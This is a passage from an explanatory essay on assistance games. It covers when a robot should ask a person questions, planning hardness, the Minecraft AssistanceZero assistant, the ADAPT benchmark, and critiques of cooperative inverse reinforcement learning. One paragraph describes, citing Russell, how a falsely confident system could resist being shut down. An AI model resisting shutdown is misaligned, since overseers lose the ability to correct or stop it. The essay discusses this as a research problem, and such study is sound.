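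In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) use this value-of-information rule to decide when a robot should ask a person to choose between two actions. They train the robot beforehand on many reward functions, and during the task it keeps a probability for each. In a driving simulation with 22 people, it asked about 8 questions on average, against about 10 for a robot that asked when it was most uncertain. Most of the second robot's questions repeated the one before. Among people who cared most about speed, the car's average speed was off by 8% with the value-of-information rule and by 15% with the uncertainty rule.

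With the original apple numbers, the rule does as well as full assistance. Before the robot starts cutting, the answer is worth 0.4 and asking costs 1, so the robot doesn't ask. When a worm appears, the answer is worth 4, so it asks. The average cost is 0.1. With the 50 contingencies, it is 1.

The plain form of the rule makes the robot ask too early when worms are more common. If half the bags have one, the answer is worth 2 before any cutting, so the robot asks at once and takes a penalty of 1. Waiting would have reduced the average penalty to 0.5. The rule compares asking now with never asking and leaves out the option of asking later, so above p = 0.25 a robot using it does no better than the two-phase robot.

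Myers and colleagues are aware of this shortsightedness and argue that another of their simplifications may offset it. Their robot scores each action as though it would know the true reward function from the next step onward. In the apple example, the two errors cancel exactly. Before cutting, the robot assumes it will know what to do about any worm, so it sees no value in asking. Once it finds a worm, it has to act without knowing, so it asks. The same assumption would lead it to buy all three fruits for Alice's pie.

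But it would buy them, or set a wormy apple aside, even if nobody would ever come home to answer, because it doesn't check whether the information will arrive. Myers and colleagues also assume that people answer immediately, which they acknowledge may not hold in fast city driving.

Acting is sometimes a better way than asking for the robot to learn what the person wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes the value of being corrected afterwards in the comparison. Suppose the person is watching when the worm appears, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance they want the apple thrown away. The robot can still throw the apple away after trimming it, but can't get it back from the bin. If the penalty is 1 when the person objects to trimming, the expected penalty for trimming is 0.6. This is lower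 than the penalty for asking, even though the person probably doesn't want the apple trimmed.

Whether such a system counts as reward learning or assistance depends on when it applies the rule. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model ask questions for as long as they are worth asking, then commit to a final action. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the method is two-phase, because all the questions come before the action, and in the kitchen it would guess about worms and lose 0.4. The robot built by Myers and colleagues applies nearly the same rule at every step. Although they call this reward learning in their title, it is an approximate form of assistance, because the robot's questions depend on what has happened in the task so far.

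Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define their problem as an assistance game and reduce it to a POMDP. But in their household cooking test, the system asks all its questions before it commits to a plan, because they don't yet have an efficient way to estimate the value of questions asked during the task. It satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences with about a fifth as many questions as the trained model from *ADAPT*, which could ask while it worked and satisfied 44%. The two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the value of timing, but it does suggest that, at present, choosing the right questions can matter more than being able to ask them at any time.

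## What it takes to build an assistant that reasons this way

The apple problem is small enough to solve by hand, because θ has two values and the robot makes only a decision or two. A robot in a real kitchen would have to plan for everything it might learn from the person, under every θ it considers possible. The quality of its plans would also depend on the accuracy of its prior over θ and its model of the person.

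### How hard the planning is

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best policy in their hidden-goal model is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a fast method for solving them. The result holds even if every action has one certain outcome. That assumption makes POMDPs in general easier, but here the person may still act at random, which is enough to keep the problem hard.

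The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. In the puzzle, two players take turns setting the variables in a list of clauses to true or false. In the assistance problem, the person secretly picks one clause as her goal and sets her variables by tossing a coin, while the assistant sets the others. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if the secret clause is true. It can be certain of that reward only if it can make every clause true however the coin lands, and deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

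Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological", because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Someone who gets out flour and butter reveals her goal much sooner. So they also studied a restricted class of cases in which the assistant has one way of helping with each action the person might take next, such as opening a door before she reaches it. If the help suits her goal, she accepts it and the assistant earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, she ignores it and loses nothing.

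Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete in this class, but a short-sighted policy comes close. It keeps a list of the goals that fit what the person has done so far, and offers the help that suits the largest share of them, weighted by prior probability. Each time she turns the help down, the total probability of the goals on the list falls by at least half. If her real goal had prior probability P, the assistant can therefore be wrong at most log₂(1/P) times, or ten times with 1,024 equally likely dishes. The average number of mistakes is at most the entropy of the prior, −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g).

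The apples fall outside this class because a person who wanted an apple trimmed loses something when the robot throws it away. Questions also fall outside it, although Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of look-ahead to handle them.

A more recent paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), studies a person and an assistant who have to learn how to work together over T rounds. In each round the person has a preference, which may have changed since the last round, and takes one action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward.

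The paper gives an algorithm for each of them. Together the algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If she and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of her actions to its policies, the shortfall grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

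Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63% unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized methods exist for a huge class of problems most computer scientists believe are hard. This limit applies to the worst case, and ordinary kitchens may be much easier. The larger obstacle to using the result is that the person has to follow her own algorithm too. Because each round consists of one action and one response, the model also can't represent a robot that starts work and asks later.

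### A Minecraft assistant

*AssistanceZero* presents an approximate method, without guarantees, for a much larger problem. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. There are about 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. The reward is 1 for each correct change to a block and -1 for each incorrect one.

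The team first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, but the resulting assistant didn't help at all. An assistant that doesn't yet know the plan gets most blocks wrong, so it mostly learns from its early rewards to leave blocks alone. After several adjustments, it still built only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network takes the history so far and outputs promising actions, the expected future reward, and guesses at the plan of the house and the person's next action. A planner uses these to simulate many possible continuations before choosing an action. Together, the assistant and a simulated person completed 79.8% of the house, compared with 70.8% for the simulated person alone. The assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated person made 158 building actions instead of 200.

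The team then trained an assistant with a better human model and tested it with 16 real people. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with three assistants in random order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for an actual human expert. Several liked how it learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

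This is good evidence that an assistance game can be solved well enough to be useful at this scale, but weaker evidence about the two designs in the kitchen, because the team didn't test a robot that learns the whole plan first and builds afterwards. The assistant also can't ask questions, since it can only move, place blocks, break them or wait.

AssistanceZero has a network that predicts the goal and a planner that acts on the prediction, but it differs from the two-module design that Shah argues against because its planner accounts for how the prediction may change. A two-phase robot's acting module receives one set of probabilities and plans as though they will never change. In AssistanceZero, each simulated continuation includes a possible action by the person, and the network then predicts the goal again from the longer history. The planner still averages over possible goals to estimate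 rewards, but it uses a different average in each continuation.

If the same planner were used in the kitchen and could ask questions, some of its simulations would include finding a worm and asking what to do. The answer would be "trim" in some of these and "throw away" in others. The planner would act differently after each answer, so the simulations would show a benefit in asking. They could also show that there is no need to ask until a worm turns up.

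### When the robot is wrongly sure

A planner like this needs a model of human behavior for its simulations, and the choice of model affects how well the assistant performs. *AssistanceZero* compares assistants trained with eight such models. Two of the models assumed that people choose nearly the best action for their goal. The people they simulated finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real participants finished 25%, and the assistants trained with these two models did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play.

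The prior can be wrong as well. In the restricted class that Fern and colleagues studied, not knowing which dishes are likely does little harm. An assistant that treats all 1,024 dishes as equally likely makes at most ten mistakes, whatever people cook. If it gives the right dish a chance of one in a million, the limit rises to 19, and if it gives the right dish no chance, there is no limit.

In the apple example, false confidence also stops the robot from asking. As before, one bag in ten contains a worm, asking a question incurs a loss of 1, and mishandling an apple incurs a loss of 10. Suppose the robot starts out 95% sure that the person wants wormy apples thrown away, when she actually wants them trimmed. When it finds a worm, it expects to lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 by guessing, which is less than the loss from asking, so it throws the apple away. It expects to lose an average of 0.05 per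 bag but actually loses 1, ten times as much as a robot that started with odds of 60 to 40 and asked.

A cruder robot that asks about worms before every job, whatever it believes, would also lose 1 per bag. If one bag in four had a worm, it would still lose 1, while the overconfident assistance robot would lose 2.5. This doesn't contradict the inequality between the two designs, because the inequality assumes that the prior is correct.

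The robot may recover by watching her. Under the human model used earlier, people who trim wormy apples are four times as likely to keep a bruised one as people who throw wormy apples away. If the robot sees her keep a bruised apple, its odds that she throws wormy ones away fall from 19 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and it will ask about the next worm. A robot that started out 99.9% sure would need to see her keep four bruised apples before it asked, and one that started out 100% sure would never ask, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

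Even with a sensible prior, a bad model of the human can give the robot the same false confidence. The robot that began with even odds stops asking about worms after it sees the person compost two bruised apples, but the person may just dislike soft fruit and be happy to cut out a worm.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a case in which the person cannot correct the robot. The two are building one of two shapes out of blocks. A person who wants the first shape must place the next block at the side, while one who wants the second can place it at the side or on top. If the robot initially assigns probability b to the first shape, seeing a block placed at the side raises that probability to 2b/(1 + b), which is still below 1/2 when b is below 1/3. The robot therefore completes the second shape after either move, however rational it assumes the person is.

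The paper's remedy is to have the robot treat her move as a deliberate hint. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by building upwards, so a block at the side is now evidence that she wants the first. This relies on another assumption, that people choose their moves with the robot's inferences in mind. The paper argues that a robot built this way is easier to steer even if the assumption is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what people do.

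False confidence also matters for shutting machines down, because CHAI hoped that uncertainty would make them defer to people. A robot that isn't sure what someone wants has a reason to let her switch it off, since she probably knows better. Russell acknowledges in the 2020 progress report that this is only a partial solution. A system with a misspecified prior can still resist being shut down if it wrongly comes to believe that it knows her preferences perfectly. The report also calls misspecification "somewhat inevitable" when machines learn preferences from people's physical behaviour.

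### How much of the problem is left

Some critics think the assistance framework leaves almost the whole problem unsolved. In *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a LessWrong forum discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one objection is that specifying a belief-updating rule that leads to the right goal is just another way of specifying the goal. Another is that a robot would stop deferring to people once it had learned a lot from them. A contributor who likes the approach still calls it a first step, because nobody has a satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what a machine can observe.

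In a separate forum exchange, a critic said that 99% of the problem lies in the update rule, and that the framework reduces this to one small component and leaves it unaddressed. Shah agreed that this was a known problem. He compared assistance games to the rocket equation: someone who wants to reach the Moon should be excited to discover it, even though nearly all the work of building a rocket remains. He thought there was about a 50% chance that the objection would eventually defeat the approach, and that at those odds the approach would obviously be worth pursuing if there were no other objections. Another critic replied that the rocket equation resolves far more of the conceptual difficulty of a Moon flight than assistance games do for alignment.

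The kitchen example supports the critics' view that the difficulty lies in modeling the human. Everything the robot learned from bruised apples depended on the figures 0.8 and 0.2, which were invented, and the framework gives no way to find the real ones. The Minecraft team could fit its human models to recordings because it had given each player a plan, so it knew θ and could see how people behaved under it. Researchers can't assign a cook her values in the same way. But reward learning needs a human model just as much, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer the two-phase robot.

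Shah, who later joined DeepMind's technical safety team, has a different reason for not working on assistance games himself. He still considers them a very good framework, but doubts that they offer a solution if advanced AI comes from scaling up deep learning. Training a neural network is in effect a search for a program that scores well on the training examples. To provide the safety benefits of assistance, the resulting program would itself have to stay uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. Many programs can behave identically on the training examples, but only some of them reason in this way, and designers can't simply choose one of those. Shah would be more enthusiastic if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

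In response to Filan's (2021) interview with Hadfield-Menell, he also wrote that assistance games are useful for thinking about systems in use, but that it is less clear how they apply to training, where usually no person is involved at each step.

AssistanceZero is somewhere in between. Its designers built in goal prediction and search, so something like assistance reasoning certainly takes place during training. But when they switched off the search at test time and let the network choose actions directly, the results were just as good, with 80.2% of the house completed. We can't tell from those scores alone whether the network would still act like a good assistant for a person unlike any in its training.

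### Whether language models ask when they should

Researchers can at least test whether trained systems behave as an assistance robot would. The *ADAPT* benchmark tests them on eight breakfast tasks, such as making an omelette, in a text-based simulated home. A second language model plays the user, with one of 16 sets of preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or having the cereal go in before the milk. About five or six preferences apply to a typical task, and the agent can ask a question at any step. All versions in the table use Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, and the scores are for users not included in the training.

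| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The untrained model asked too little. Training made it ask about seven more questions per task, or roughly 15 for each additional preference satisfied. Going from the trained model to one that asks before every action adds about 30 questions for each additional preference satisfied. Whether either increase is worthwhile depends on how much the user minds being asked, and the training method does not penalize questions. The agent that always asked also asked some questions it could have answered by checking, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

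One variant supports Shah's concern about training. The team trained the model to copy an expert that already knew the user's preferences and so never needed to ask. As a result, the trained model asked only 0.9 questions per task and satisfied 16.5% of preferences, far fewer than before training. The successful method added questions to the training examples wherever an answer would have made the expert's next action easier to predict.

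More recent models don't necessarily have good timing either, as the tests by Gulati and colleagues showed.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, studied agents that can request help only a limited number of times. The help comes from a stronger model or from extra search, so it makes up for a lack of ability and doesn't tell the agent what anyone wants, but the problem of when to ask is similar. They trained a model to estimate the chance of success from each point in a household task. These estimates worked well for deciding when to give up but poorly for deciding when to ask for help. A request would get the agent past a hard step, but the weaker model would then take over and soon need help again. This switching kept the agent in situations where it was unlikely to succeed.

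Min and colleagues did better by working out how each request for help would change the rest of the task, including how many more requests would follow. Their agent requests help when the gain in its chance of success, divided by the expected number of extra requests, exceeds a set threshold. In their tests, this did about as well as getting help at every step, with roughly one request per task instead of eight.
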